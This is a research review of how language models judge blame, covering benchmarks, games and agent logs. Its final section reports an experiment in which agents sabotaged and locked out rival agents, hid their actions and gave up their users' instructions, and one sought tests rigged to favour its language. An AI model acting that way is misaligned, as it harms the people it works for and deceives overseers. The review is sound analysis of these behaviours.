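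A standard flip is a pair of answers in which the model blames circumstances when it answers as the actor but blames the agent when it answers as the reviewer. A reverse flip is the opposite. A model that was inconsistent at random would make about as many of one as the other, so subtracting reverse flips from standard flips shows how much of the inconsistency is systematic. The difference also equals the gap between the two roles in how often the model blames circumstances. There are 100 records of each kind, so each count is also a percentage.

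| Records | Model | Standard flips | Reverse flips | Difference | Internal both times | External both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human and agent | GPT-5.1 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 94 | 0 |
| Human and agent | GPT-5 | 22 | 1 | 21 | 72 | 5 |
| Human and agent | GPT-5-mini | 17 | 1 | 16 | 79 | 3 |
| Human and agent | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 13 | 2 | 11 | 83 | 2 |
| Human and agent | Qwen3-4B | 29 | 4 | 25 | 51 | 16 |
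| Human and agent | QwQ-32B | 18 | 3 | 15 | 74 | 5 |
| Two agents | GPT-5.1 | 23 | 3 | 20 | 42 | 32 |
| Two agents | GPT-5 | 23 | 10 | 13 | 33 | 34 |
| Two agents | GPT-5-mini | 23 | 5 | 18 | 32 | 40 |
| Two agents | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31 | 8 | 23 | 31 | 30 |
| Two agents | Qwen3-4B | 29 | 3 | 26 | 32 | 36 |
| Two agents | QwQ-32B | 25 | 4 | 21 | 28 | 43 |

Every model made more standard than reverse flips with both kinds of record. Only GPT-5.1's difference, five against one, could easily be due to chance, since six coin tosses would split at least that unevenly about one time in five. Li and colleagues report that changing the role changes the verdict in over 20% of cases for most models. That figure counts both kinds of flip, so it overstates the asymmetry. For example, when DeepSeek-V3.2 judges two agents, the total is 39 but the systematic part is 23.

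GPT-5.1's figure of 5 in the human-agent records is low because it blamed the agent almost every time, in 95 records when the agent was the actor and 99 when it was the reviewer, which left little room for flips. When judging two agents, it blamed the agent in both roles only 42 times and made 23 standard flips, the same number as GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. These results weaken Li and colleagues' interpretation of the low figure as a sign that more capable models have less of the bias.

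GPT-5.1 may therefore favour human users over agents, perhaps because its training rewarded deference to users. But Li and colleagues instructed GPT-5.1 to write the human-agent records so that the person makes a normal request and the agent confidently delivers the wrong thing. All six models blamed the agent in both roles more often in these records than in those with two agents, so the records may just make the agent look worse. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could show a model the same record twice and change only whether a person or a program made the request.

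GPT-5.1 judged records it had written, which makes its results harder to compare with the other models'. Li and colleagues report no human judgements of the records, so the benchmark does not show whether people would be more or less consistent than the models.

Another problem is that the forced choice kept models from giving the natural verdict on the clean-up record, that both agents were partly at fault. A model that put slightly more than half the blame on the second agent as a reviewer, and slightly less than half as the actor, would be counted as completely reversing its judgement. A scale for dividing responsibility, like the one Leib and colleagues' evaluators used, would show how far the judgement had moved.

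The models had not done the work that the actor prompt attributed to them. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) tested ten models and found that a model rates actions more leniently when the conversation presents those actions as its own. The effect was strongest for actions the model had just generated, and much weaker or absent for actions by other models or people. Results from a prompt that only tells an agent "you did this" may therefore understate how leniently it judges its own work.

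But models that have actually made a mistake do not always blame circumstances. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six models misjudged authors' ages and then explained their errors, blaming the text or the set-up in only 4 of 603 sessions. A wrong guess about someone's age is harder to excuse than an error made under a vague instruction, and these models explained their errors in their own words instead of choosing between two causes.

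### Training a model to judge consistently

Li and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to give the same verdict in both roles. This required failures with a known cause, so they used questions about financial reports and database queries, which one component answers from material that another retrieves. They labeled the cause external to the answering component if the retrieved material lacked something necessary, and internal if the material was sufficient but the answer was wrong. A third label covered correct answers.

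GPT-5.1 wrote example reasoning for each case in three steps: a biased first reaction that suits the role, a check of that reaction against the evidence, and a conclusion. The small model first learned to imitate these examples. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for following the format, naming the right cause and producing the right answer.

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Correct cause, financial | Standard flips, financial | Correct cause, database | Standard flips, database |
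|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges from both roles | 50.0% | 22.7% | 35.4% | 22.2% |
| Also told to use the three steps | 57.6% | 14.1% | 45.8% | 15.6% |
| Trained | 71.2% | 5.4% | 61.4% | 10.2% |

Without the reward for naming the right cause, standard flips on the financial questions rose from 5.4% to 16.8%, worse than the 12.4% the model reached from imitation alone. Learning to answer questions correctly therefore does not by itself make a model assign fault consistently. The training also reduced standard flips on the ambiguous records involving two agents, from 29 to 11.

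The trained model scored 61.4% on the database questions, but about 65% of the cases in that evaluation set carried the "correct answer" label. If the score covers the whole set, a model that never found fault would have scored higher. The trained model also still changed its verdict when its role changed in 21.9% of database cases, counting changes in every direction. On the financial questions, the most common label covers only 42% of cases, so the trained model's 71.2% is a clear improvement over always choosing that label.

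The remedy teaches a model to check whether necessary evidence was missing. In the shutdown, an agent could similarly learn to check the log before deciding that another agent had drawn too much. This would not help it tell greed from malice, because the log does not record motives.

### Inferring a hidden role

Natural language inference (NLI) is a standard test in which a language model decides whether a text supports or contradicts a statement. Quan, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Latent Intentions*, extend it to other agents' intentions and call the result Attributional NLI. The model first picks the intention that best explains what another agent has said or done, then draws a conclusion from that intention and the observed facts. In their example, a chief executive cancels a closing meeting while the board talks to another bidder. An adviser infers that the company wants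 a bidding war and concludes that the client should raise its offer slightly and set a deadline.

The test was a word game for six players. Five citizens receive the same word, such as "Earl Grey tea", and one spy receives a similar word, such as "Ceylon tea". No player, including the spy, knows who the spy is. Each player describes their word in one true sentence, and then everyone votes to eliminate someone. The citizens win if they eliminate the spy. The spy wins if they survive until only two players remain, or if the vote is tied three rounds in a row.

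Quan and colleagues compared three kinds of player, each built on four language models. The basic player went straight from the descriptions to a vote. The two-stage player first inferred who was the spy, including whether it might be the spy itself. The third kind added a theorem prover, a program that checks logical arguments, to test whether the other players' descriptions fitted its own word. In a tournament between the three kinds, the basic player won 9.58% of its games as the spy, the two-stage player won 13.75%, and the player with the theorem prover won 17.08%.

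The tournament's design implies 240 games for each kind of spy, and these figures fit 23, 33 and 41 wins. The ten-win gap between the basic and two-stage spies could easily be luck. The comparison is also uneven, because each kind of spy faced only citizens of the other two kinds. The basic spies faced the two stronger kinds of citizen and the spies with theorem provers faced the two weaker kinds, so some of the difference in win rates must come from the opponents.

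The researchers also define an attributional score:

score = [similarity to the citizens' word ÷ similarity to the spy's word] × average similarity to the other players' descriptions

The first part compares a player's description with reference definitions of the two words. When GPT-4o played the spy against citizens using GPT-4o-mini, it scored 0.60 as a basic player, 0.69 as a two-stage player and 0.78 with the theorem prover. The score measures how well a player's description blends in, but a spy could blend in by copying the others without working out who anyone was. How often each player identified the spy would be a more direct measure.

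The hidden "intention" is also just the word a player holds, so the citizens can find the spy by noticing a description that doesn't fit, without deciding why a player did something harmful. When the two words were not very similar, the spy always lost in the first round. Quan and colleagues acknowledge that their game reduces attribution to two roles and favours word meanings over behaviour and social norms. Still, the game records the hidden fact that players have to infer, which the dictator game does not. A resource game could do the same by secretly telling some players to maximise their own units and others to minimise everyone else's, then asking the remaining players which was which.

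### Cases with victims

Nobody gets hurt in the box-lifting cases or the word game, and most of the ambiguous failures are small frustrations at work. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) uses more serious cases, including a car accident, a drowning and an allergic reaction. In another case, workers are cleaning inside one of two buildings. A general who doesn't know this allows a platoon leader to shell either building. The platoon leader knows but orders a soldier to fire on the building with the workers inside, and the soldier, who also knows, obeys.

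The researchers asked separately how responsible each of the three agents was and how much blame each deserved, with four possible answers from "no" to "high". Models could therefore hold several agents fully to blame, or none, which the forced choice in the Ambiguous Failure Benchmark does not allow. A second set of cases came from an online forum where people describe real disputes and ask who was in the wrong. Language models rewrote and screened these stories, but two human experts in social psychology supplied the reference answers for both sets.

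The two experts chose the same answer 86.8% of the time, and the researchers kept only those 7,639 questions. They then tested 32 models. Grok-4.3 agreed with the experts most often, on 58% of the questions. This is a modest result, since removing the disputed questions should have made the test easier. The experts' shared opinion may also differ from the public's, because two specialists are a very small sample.

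Across all 32 models, exact agreement with the experts was higher for responsibility (43.1%) than for blame (39.8%). But the models' rankings of the agents within a case were closer to the experts' rankings for blame (average correlation 0.40) than for responsibility (0.35). A model can therefore rank the platoon leader as more blameworthy than the general, as the experts did, and still differ from them on how much blame each deserves.

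Asking the models to reason step by step raised their average agreement from 40.5% to 43.1%, but asking them to review their first answer made no difference. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) similarly found that, in a healthcare vignette, reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, rated responsibility about as people did on all three questions. Other models' ratings were about 0.3 points lower than people's on two of the questions, on a five-point scale.

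Yu and colleagues also examined the internal activity of five small models for signs of the factors that people weigh. Simple classifiers could often tell from this activity whether an agent in the story had acted deliberately and whether the agent had a duty to prevent the harm. When the researchers strengthened the pattern for either factor in the middle and later layers, the model tended to assign more responsibility and blame, and weakening it had the opposite effect. This is better evidence of how the models judge than answers that match people's alone, although the models were much smaller than the leading ones.

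"Intention" in this study means only that an agent performed the act on purpose. By that definition, a greedy A and a spiteful A both intended to draw 6 units, so the results do not show whether language models can tell the two apart. Researchers could test this by asking the models to rate each motive on Raihani and Bell's separate sliders.

A model that only reads a case has nothing to lose and no part in the harm to excuse. Its verdict may therefore be a poor guide to how it would assign blame after a joint loss in a game it had played itself.

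## Language models as players in allocation and commons games

Researchers can also ask a language model to judge a loss that it has just helped to cause. The model plays a game with a partner, shares the result and then states how much of the blame is its own. This is a first-person judgement, unlike the third-person judgements used in written cases. The closest comparison with people uses a game that hundreds of people had already played for money. In other games, language models can punish, fine or expel one another, but it is harder to tell whether they do so because they blame someone.

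### A foraging game for two

Deng, Garg and Mobbs (2026), at Caltech, designed the game to study how two people with different attitudes to risk make decisions together. According to their preprint, *Blame and Compromise During Risky Dyadic Foraging*, 250 people took part in an exploratory study and 514 in a second study to confirm the results. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, Okada and the same three researchers had 800 software agents play the game. All the agents used Llama-3.3-70B, a model Meta released in 2024.

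Players look for rewards along a row of nine locations, with a predator at the far end. A player at location L earns L² points if the predator does not attack, so a player earns 9 points at location 3 and 81 at location 9. A player who is attacked loses 10 points at any location. Attacks are more likely closer to the predator, but players have to learn how likely from experience. Players face two predators, one more dangerous than the other, and each player first plays 60 rounds alone against each predator.

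The player then plays 60 rounds with a partner. In each round, both players predict what the other will choose and then privately choose a location. The game puts them both at the midpoint of their choices, rounded up. If A chooses 4 and B chooses 7, both end up at location 6. Each earns 36 points if the predator stays away and loses 10 if it attacks. They then see each other's choices.

The midpoint rule lets a player either accommodate a partner or offset the partner's choice. Suppose A wants to be at location 5 and expects B to choose 8. A can compromise by choosing 6, which puts the pair at 7, or offset B's choice by choosing 2, which puts the pair at 5.

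After every round, each player rates their own share of responsibility for the result as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, where 0 means the partner was entirely responsible and 1 means the player was. Players rate credit after a win and blame after an attack. The partner never sees the rating, so players can't use it to apologise or threaten. Players are never asked whether their partner meant any harm, so the ratings measure blame for a shared loss but not what players thought of each other's motives.

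### Claiming credit and accepting blame

The researchers measured egocentric bias as the gap between the average share of credit a player claimed after wins and the average share of blame the player accepted after losses. A positive gap can be fair for one player, because someone who held back made an attack less likely and may deserve less blame for a loss than credit for a win. The bolder partner would then deserve more blame than credit. If partners agreed on how to divide every outcome, their shares would always add up to 1, and the gaps would cancel out across all players. An average gap above zero therefore shows that players together claim too much credit, accept too little blame, or both.

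The average bias was 0.081 in people and 0.031 in agents. Adjacent answers on the scale are 0.25 apart, so these biases were about a third and an eighth of a step. Agents also differed less from one another than people did, so the two biases were nearly the same size relative to the variation within each group (0.48 standard deviations in people and 0.43 in agents).

The table shows how much credit and blame players gave themselves, depending on where they chose to go. The last row adds the figures for the safer and riskier partners. This sum is approximate because the researchers averaged over players rather than pairs.

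| Player's choice | People: credit | People: blame | Agents: credit | Agents: blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer than the partner's | 0.469 | 0.300 | 0.434 | 0.430 |
| Same as the partner's | 0.524 | 0.501 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Riskier than the partner's | 0.656 | 0.619 | 0.656 | 0.568 |
| Safer and riskier added | 1.125 | 0.919 | 1.090 | 0.998 |

When two people chose differently, they claimed about 112% of the credit between them and accepted about 92% of the blame. Two agents claimed about 109% of the credit but accepted almost exactly 100% of the blame. So the agents seem biased only in claiming too much credit, whereas people also avoided blame.

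Most of the difference comes from the safer player in each pair. A cautious person who was attacked anyway could point out that their partner had pulled them both forward, and people's answers suggest that they reasoned this way. The safer agent accepted 43% of the blame for a loss, even though its choice had made the loss less likely than matching its partner would have. It also claimed 43% of the credit.

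The outcome also had opposite effects on people and agents. In both, players who went further forward than their partners took more of the responsibility. For a player four locations ahead, the researchers' estimates imply these increases in the player's own share, compared with a player at the same location as the partner:

| | After a win | After an attack |
|---|---|---|
| People | +0.17 | +0.26 |
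| Agents | +0.20 | +0.14 |

The human pattern is easier to defend than the agents'. After an attack, only the bolder choice had made the loss more likely. After a win, both players can claim credit, because the bolder choice made the reward larger and the safer one made it easier to get. In Caltech's *Coming to a Consensus During Risky Decision-Making*, Deng similarly guesses that people who take less risk think they are keeping the group safe. The difference between two players' choices should therefore matter more for blame than for credit, as it did for people. It mattered less for agents, although their judgments after wins were fairly close to people's, as other models' were in the box-lifting cases.

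Deng was surprised to find a bias in people, because this kind of bias usually depends on ambiguity and they could see exactly what each player had chosen. However, even when players know who did what, they can still disagree about which choice helped.

Other research suggests that people may simply give higher responsibility ratings for good outcomes. In *Shared responsibility decreases the sense of agency in the human brain*, 40 participants felt more responsible for good outcomes than for bad ones, and the gap was about as large when they acted alone, with nobody else to blame, as when they acted in a pair or group. *How responsibility attributions to self and others relate to outcome ownership* notes that people show a similar gap when they judge another person or their whole group. This tendency can't explain the bias in the foraging game, because the game's single scale lets players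 claim more credit only by giving their partner less.

The agents' answers varied little, which their averages don't show. They answered 0.5 in 74% of rounds and never answered 1. Over 60 rounds, the average agent used 2.2 of the five possible answers, while the average person used 4.0. The safer agents could have averaged 0.430 by answering 0.25 a little over a quarter of the time and 0.5 otherwise, so that average doesn't show that they typically thought they were slightly less to blame.

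An answer of 0.5 may be a real judgement, since both choices count equally towards the midpoint, or it may be a default. The prompt asked for a single line, which left the agent no room to reason first. It also began with a short description of the agent's attitude to risk. The descriptions for half of the agents told them to weigh things "equally" or "evenly", which might have pushed them towards the middle answer on a different question. Comparing agents with different descriptions would test this, and a scale from 0 to 100 would show whether the agents that answered 0.5 leaned either way.

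### Whether blame goes with compromise

People with a stronger egocentric bias compromised less. The researchers measured compromise by fitting a model to each player's choices, with a social weight between −1 and 1. A player with a weight of 0 ignores the partner, one with a positive weight moves towards the location the partner is expected to choose, and one with a negative weight moves the other way to offset that choice. The average weight was 0.34 in people and 0.21 in agents, and 22% of people and 42% of agents had a weight of zero or below.

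The correlation between bias and social weight was −0.25 in people and −0.15 in agents. After the researchers controlled for how far apart the two partners' choices were, it shrank to −0.13 in people and −0.04 in agents, and the agents' figure could easily be due to chance. Okada and colleagues conclude that agents' judgements of responsibility are largely unrelated to how they behave, and warn against relying on them to oversee agents.

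Some evidence suggests that people and agents differ in this respect, but it is not conclusive. The gap between −0.13 and −0.04 is just short of statistical significance at the usual threshold (p = 0.063), though another analysis, which included both partners' weights, found a weaker link in agents (p = 0.011). The link is not strong even in people, where a correlation of −0.25 means bias accounts for about 6% of the variation in social weight. Both measures also come from the same 60 rounds, so they show that biased players compromise less overall, but not that blaming a partner in one round affects the next choice.

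The agents hardly reacted to anything from one round to the next, so they had little chance to act on blame. People's next move was 0.36 of a location further back after an attack than after a win, while agents' next move was only 0.04 further back. A person four locations ahead of a partner tended to close the gap by about 1.5 locations in the next round, but an agent closed it by only 0.3. People also responded to their partner's last move, whereas the agents showed no detectable response.

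Even so, agents and people compromised by similar amounts. In human pairs, the bolder person moved an average of 0.54 locations towards the partner, and the more cautious person moved 0.34. In agent pairs, the more cautious agent moved further, by 0.67 locations compared with 0.36 for the bolder one. A cautious agent that moves forward also earns more when it is not attacked, so it may have been following the rewards instead of accommodating its partner. Playing in pairs raised agents' earnings by 2.44 points a round, compared with 1.44 for people.

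The descriptions of risk attitudes may partly explain this rigidity. Without them, the agents' attitudes to risk varied only about half as much as people's, so Okada and colleagues gave each agent one of three "personas" to create partners who would disagree. The persona was in the prompt every time the agent made a choice, so the agent had an instruction about risk that no human player had. The personas' names can also mislead, since the "averse" persona told agents to look for the highest average payoff, which is a neutral attitude to risk, although these agents did play cautiously. Half of the agents had the "risky" persona, and as a group the agents went further forward than people did.

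All of these results come from one model, which is now old. Its points had no real value, whereas people's pay depended on theirs. The study is still the best direct evidence of how language-model agents divide blame for a shared loss, because the model and the people played by the same rules and the researchers analysed their answers in the same way.

### Paying to punish a stranger

Players in the foraging game give up nothing when they blame a partner, but observers in *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) had to give up points to punish someone. The study compared 4,068 language-model agents with 1,159 adults across 796,100 decisions.

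A dictator divided 30 points with a receiver. An observer with 10 points of their own saw the split and could either accept it or punish the dictator by reducing the dictator's earnings to zero. To punish, the observer had to give up between 0 and 9 points, depending on the trial. The agents used GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek-V3, which answer directly, and the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. In the main study, observers also rated how pleasant and how intense their feelings were after seeing the split and again after deciding.

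All four models punished more often than people did. The odds of punishing were about 12 times a person's for o3-mini, 35 times for GPT-3.5 and 45 times for DeepSeek-R1. The paper's two statistics for DeepSeek-V3 contradict each other. People punished more as the split became more unequal and less as the cost of punishing rose. The models' punishment rate jumped between an even split and a 16–14 split, then stayed about the same up to 20–10. Cost generally affected the models less than it affected people, and GPT-3.5 even punished more when punishing cost more.

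A dictator who keeps 16 points has taken only one more than a fair share, yet an observer may pay 9 of their 10 points to take away all 16. Observers who do this can't be trying to even out the payoffs between the dictator and the receiver, because the punishment widens the gap from 2 points to 14. Liu and colleagues describe the models as following something like a rule that equal splits are acceptable and all others deserve punishment. Blame usually comes in degrees, and although observers could not choose a lighter punishment, they could punish small offences less often, as people did.

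After unfair splits, the models also rated their feelings between 19 and 48 points more negative than people did, on a scale from −100 to 100. Three of the models were more likely to punish when their ratings were more negative, with correlations from −0.44 to −0.73. The correlation was −0.19 in people and −0.10 in GPT-3.5. But a single rule about unequal splits could produce both the negative ratings and the punishments, without either affecting the other.

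Liu and colleagues therefore ran the game again without asking about feelings, and observers punished less. Asking about feelings had increased punishment more in GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 than in people, and about as much in o3-mini. People also punished more after rating their feelings than after solving a maths problem on the same grid, so using the grid alone does not explain the effect in people.

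The researchers take this as the first causal evidence that emotion guides language models' moral decisions. A simpler explanation is that a model bases each answer on the text so far, and once that text contains a very negative rating of the split, punishing is the consistent way to continue. The question may also suggest to the model that the split ought to upset it. Whatever the explanation, asking a model how it feels about an unfair act can change what it does next. Researchers who want to measure both blame and punishment should probably ask about blame only after the model has decided whether to punish, or ask a separate group of agents.

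Dictators in this game always chose the split on purpose, without an excuse such as the unlucky roll in the trembling-hand game, and observers did not rate motives. A model that blamed greedy dictators would therefore have made the same choices as one that just enforced equal division.

### Fines and exile in a shared fishery

Language models have also played games with a common-pool resource. The best known is GovSim, which Piatti and colleagues introduced in 2024. A group of agents fishes in the same lake round after round, and the stock collapses if they take too much. The agents can talk to each other and reflect on what happened. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) reports that most groups failed to preserve the resource. Groups did better when the prompt included what would happen if everybody fished above a certain amount.

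GovSim mainly measures how long the resource lasts and how efficiently the group uses it. These measures show how well the group did as a whole, but not whom its members held responsible. Later versions let agents act against each other, which might reveal more about whom they blame.

Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, built a version of the commons game in which each agent sees what a few others have recently done and how they fared, and can then punish one of them. The punisher loses some wealth and the target loses a fixed amount. An agent whose wealth falls below zero starves. The group also votes on a shared rule, such as preserving the lake for future generations. Each agent has to judge for itself whether a member has broken the rule, because the game doesn't calculate this.

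Choosing whom to punish is closer to blame than an automatic fine is, but Gupta and colleagues don't report whom the agents punished or why. They report how long the groups survived and how their rules developed. An agent might have picked the heaviest fisher, the richest member or one that had punished it before. The study also provides no evidence that punishment by language models protected the fishery. The researchers switched punishment off only in a simulation with simple rule-following agents, where cooperation then collapsed faster. In the experiments with language models, they instead removed the voting and the information about other agents' success.

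In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let agents write their own laws. Five agents share a lake for up to 12 rounds. The remaining fish double after each harvest, up to the lake's capacity of 100, so a full lake can supply 50 fish a round indefinitely. Each agent needs 7 fish a round, so the group needs 35. An agent that falls short has to use its savings, and when those run out it leaves the game permanently.

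Agents can propose laws, written as short computer programs, that limit catches, charge penalties, move resources between members or expel someone. The system tests each proposal and shows the voters a preview of its effects. A law that wins a majority runs automatically in every later round. Rehm tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. The agents made 2,171 proposals in the main experiment.

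| Type of law | Share of proposals | Share of these that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Catch limits | 46.6% | 35.4% |
| Welfare | 29.5% | 23.4% |
| Exile, when the preview named who would go | 16.9% | 1.6% |
| Exile, when the preview named nobody | 4.5% | 7.1% |

Agents proposed to exile an identified member about 367 times, but only about six of these proposals passed. There are good reasons to doubt that exile expressed blame. If it did, this result would suggest that agents often blame one another but rarely agree on who is at fault.

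In the harshest version of the game, the lake's capacity falls to 56, so it can supply only 28 fish a round, exactly enough for four agents. Expelling any one member would balance supply and demand, whether or not that member had ever overfished. Rehm also ran this version with a shared treasury that held 100 units from the start. Proposals to exile someone almost disappeared, although the study's measure of overfishing hardly changed (57.7% without the treasury and 57.3% with it). Agents who wanted to punish overfishing would have had as much reason to propose exile as before, so it seems that agents had proposed it mainly because there was not enough to eat.

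The votes suggest the same. Rehm showed agents one exile law in different forms and counted how many voted for it. Approval was 8% when the preview named a member who would be removed immediately, and 55% when the removal would happen only in some future crisis. Blame needs a known individual, so this looks more like reluctance to harm one. Votes also depended on who would suffer. Qwen 3.5 122B approved its own proposals 85% of the time when the preview showed that another agent would have to leave, and 3% of the time when it showed that Qwen's own agent would. In one test, a single sentence of framing raised agents' approval of their own removal from 2.5% to 91%, so a vote for exile may reflect the ballot's wording more than any settled view of the member concerned.

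A fine is even weaker evidence of blame once it is law, because the program charges every agent that exceeds the limit, including one that misread the rule, and no agent has to judge the offender. The agents who voted for the fine may have disapproved of overfishing, or they may just have expected the fine to prevent it.

To find out whether a sanction expresses blame, researchers would have to vary an agent's excuse while keeping its catch the same. Suppose the limit is 10 fish and two agents each take 12, one on purpose and the other because it was given the wrong limit. An agent that only enforces the rule would punish them equally, while one that blames would punish the misinformed agent less. None of these fishery studies makes this comparison. The punishing agent would also need to choose the size of the penalty, since exile and a fixed fine can't express a small amount of blame.

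### A shared reserve with nobody to accuse

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' energy game is much like the shutdown case. Four agents draw electricity from a shared reserve that refills more slowly when it is depleted. Each agent is instructed to keep its own supply going. All four use the same model, either GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3. They can store energy, reduce their use or contribute to the reserve, but they cannot communicate or see what the others have withdrawn.

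The agents preserved the reserve as long as the group's needs did not exceed the most it could replace in a round. When needs exceeded that maximum by 20%, the agents requested an average of 1.21 times that maximum early in the game. By rounds 5 to 7, the reserve had fallen below the level at which it refilled fastest, and the agents had less electricity later. The researchers calculated that even players who cared only about their own supply could have sustained the reserve if they had given enough weight to the future.

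An agent in this game can see that the reserve is shrinking but can't tell who is responsible or retaliate against a particular agent. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues describe the result as a coordination failure, in which individually harmless actions add up to a harmful outcome. A group can therefore ruin a shared resource without hostility or mistaken blame. The same game could measure blame if researchers showed each agent the others' withdrawals after the reserve runs low and asked it to divide the responsibility among all four. Because the agents are copies of one model with the same goal, an agent that assigned itself a smaller share than it gave others who had drawn the same amount would show a clear egocentric bias.

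### Favouring one's own group

Agents may also treat others badly when no one has done anything wrong. In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026), 64 agents using GPT-4o-mini divided points between two other participants. The experiment follows a classic 1970s method, which showed that people favour their own group even when the groups are meaningless.

The researchers told each agent that it was a student in one of two groups. In one condition, both groups consisted of agents. In the other, the 64 agents formed one group and the researchers told them that everyone in the other group was human, although no people took part. Each agent picked one of 13 columns, each of which gave a fixed number of points to each recipient. The agent never received points from its own decision. The columns came from three sets, which differed in how many points the other group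 lost when an agent favoured its own.

| Set | Column that most favours own group (own, other) | Middle column (own, other) |
|---|---|---|
| Double penalty | 12, −21 | 0, 0 |
| Equal penalty | 18, 6 | 12, 12 |
| Half penalty | 19, −14 | −2, −2 |

When both recipients belonged to the same group, agents tended to choose columns near the middle. When the recipients came from different groups and both groups consisted of agents, the agents moved towards columns that favoured their own group in all three sets. This shift disappeared when they believed the other group was human. In Godazgar and colleagues' bargaining experiment, by contrast, people offered less to players they believed to be AI. The two results aren't a fair comparison of people and models, because the agents in Wang and colleagues' experiment had nothing of their own to bargain over.

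An agent that gives a member of the other group −14 points harms that recipient but does not necessarily blame them. The recipient has not caused a loss, broken a rule or made any choice, and the agent has no information about them except their group. One agent that chose this column gave supporting its own group member as its reason and did not accuse the other recipient of anything.

The experiment can't distinguish favouritism from hostility either, because one recipient's gain is nearly always the other's loss, as in a dictator game. It also doesn't fully rule out self-interest. The prompt stated that each agent's final result depended on how others allocated points to it, so an agent might have favoured its group so that the group would favour it in return.

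Researchers could use this task to measure blame by having one recipient cause a loss first, through carelessness in some trials and bad luck in others. If the agent blames that recipient, it should choose a less generous column after carelessness than after bad luck.

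## What records of agents at work show

In a game, researchers can stop after each round and ask the players who was to blame. Agents doing ordinary work leave a log of their actions and sometimes a reasoning trace, the text a model writes before it acts. Agents can assign blame in these records without being asked, but researchers then have to decide what counts as blame, and the records rarely include a right answer to check the agent's judgment against.

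### Three agents with incompatible orders

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers do know why the agents clashed. They told three copies of one Claude model to migrate the same Python backend (the part of an application that runs on a server) to another programming language. Each copy had a different target language, and none knew at first that the others existed. The backend could end up in only one language, so the copies were competing over it. The researchers ran 120 four-hour episodes for each of several models.

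According to Anthropic, every model it tested quickly assumed that the other agents were hindering its work on purpose. The agents protected what they had built and sabotaged their rivals. They interfered with one another's programs, blocked access and disguised what they were doing, and the sabotage became more aggressive over time.

Anthropic sorted the episodes into four kinds of ending: force, where one agent locked the others out; passivity, where all but one agent refused to take any further part; truce, where all three agents agreed to a resolution; and no settlement. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its episodes, but most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or without a settlement.

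Some agents worked out that the others had conflicting instructions and were not hostile. In many of these episodes, they wrote apologies, removed their malicious code and asked for a human to step in. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had "behaved with integrity" and that it had behaved badly itself.

The 98% figure overstates how peaceful Mythos 5 was. In some episodes, one agent won by force and then undid the lockout, and Anthropic's chart shows these as eventual truces. A truce could also be self-interested. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents held a contest to see which language performed best, and the losers gave up on their users' instructions. In one of these, the agent working in Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but that Rust would probably win.

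### From traces to a measure of blame

Anthropic wrote the instructions, so it knows why each agent first interfered with the others. The cause was a conflicting instruction, one of the four explanations of a harmful act, so an agent that began by assuming malice was wrong. Dictator games don't let researchers check in this way whether an attribution is correct.

However, the check works only for the first clash. Once one agent has retaliated, the next interference may be deliberate obstruction, so an agent that calls it that may be right. "On purpose" is also ambiguous, because an agent that deliberately replaces a rival's code with its own may only want to finish its job.

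The agents' actions don't establish what they believed. A Mythos Preview agent noted that locking the others out was "potentially harmful to real colleagues" but still considered it, because the alternative might be an endless fight that left the system unusable. It was considering force against agents it did not describe as enemies. Another agent could be sure that its rivals were malicious and still give up, which Anthropic would count as passivity.

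Anthropic reports how often conflicts ended in each way and how long they took. For the agents' views of one another's motives, it gives a general statement and a few quoted traces. There were three agents in each episode, so each model produced 360 sets of actions and traces, but Anthropic gives no count of how many accused another agent of hostility. To produce one, a coder would have to read all of them and record, for each agent:

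- when it first noticed the interference, and what evidence it had by then
- which explanation it gave, if any: an accident, self-interest, a conflicting instruction or a wish to obstruct
- whether it had already sabotaged another agent, or another agent had sabotaged it
- what it did next
- whether it later changed its explanation, and what it had just learned when it did

At least two people should code the traces separately, without knowing which model wrote them or how the episode ended. A coder who knows an episode ended in a lockout will tend to read hostility into the early remarks. Coders should also take an agent's explanation of the harm only from what the agent wrote. If they treated sabotage as proof that an agent saw its rivals as hostile, nobody could use the data to test whether seeing hostility leads to sabotage.

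A trace may leave out whatever drove the action. A count of accusations would also need a baseline. Researchers could run the same task twice, once with a software fault causing the interference and once with an agent under orders to obstruct. This would show whether a model can tell deliberate obstruction from a fault or accuses its rivals in both cases.

Anthropic suspects that Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 kept escalating because they failed to consider the other agents' goals. That may be right, but the outcomes alone can't confirm it, because Mythos 5 might suspect its rivals just as often as the other two models do and be better at making peace.

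### Naming the step that failed

Developers read these logs to find out what to fix. In failure attribution, a person or a language model reads the record of a failed job and names the agent and the step at fault. The best-known benchmark for this task, Who&When (2025), has 184 failed jobs. Human experts labelled each with one agent and one step.

*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the usual test, in which a step counts as decisive if correcting it and letting the job run on from there makes the job succeed. Several steps can pass this test, and by convention the earliest one gets the blame.

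This is the simplest counterfactual test of cause with a tie-break added. In the shutdown, A's draw and B's draw both pass the test, so whichever of them the log lists first takes all the blame, even though the order doesn't change how much either drew. If A and B had each drawn 8, neither draw would pass, so no step would be decisive.

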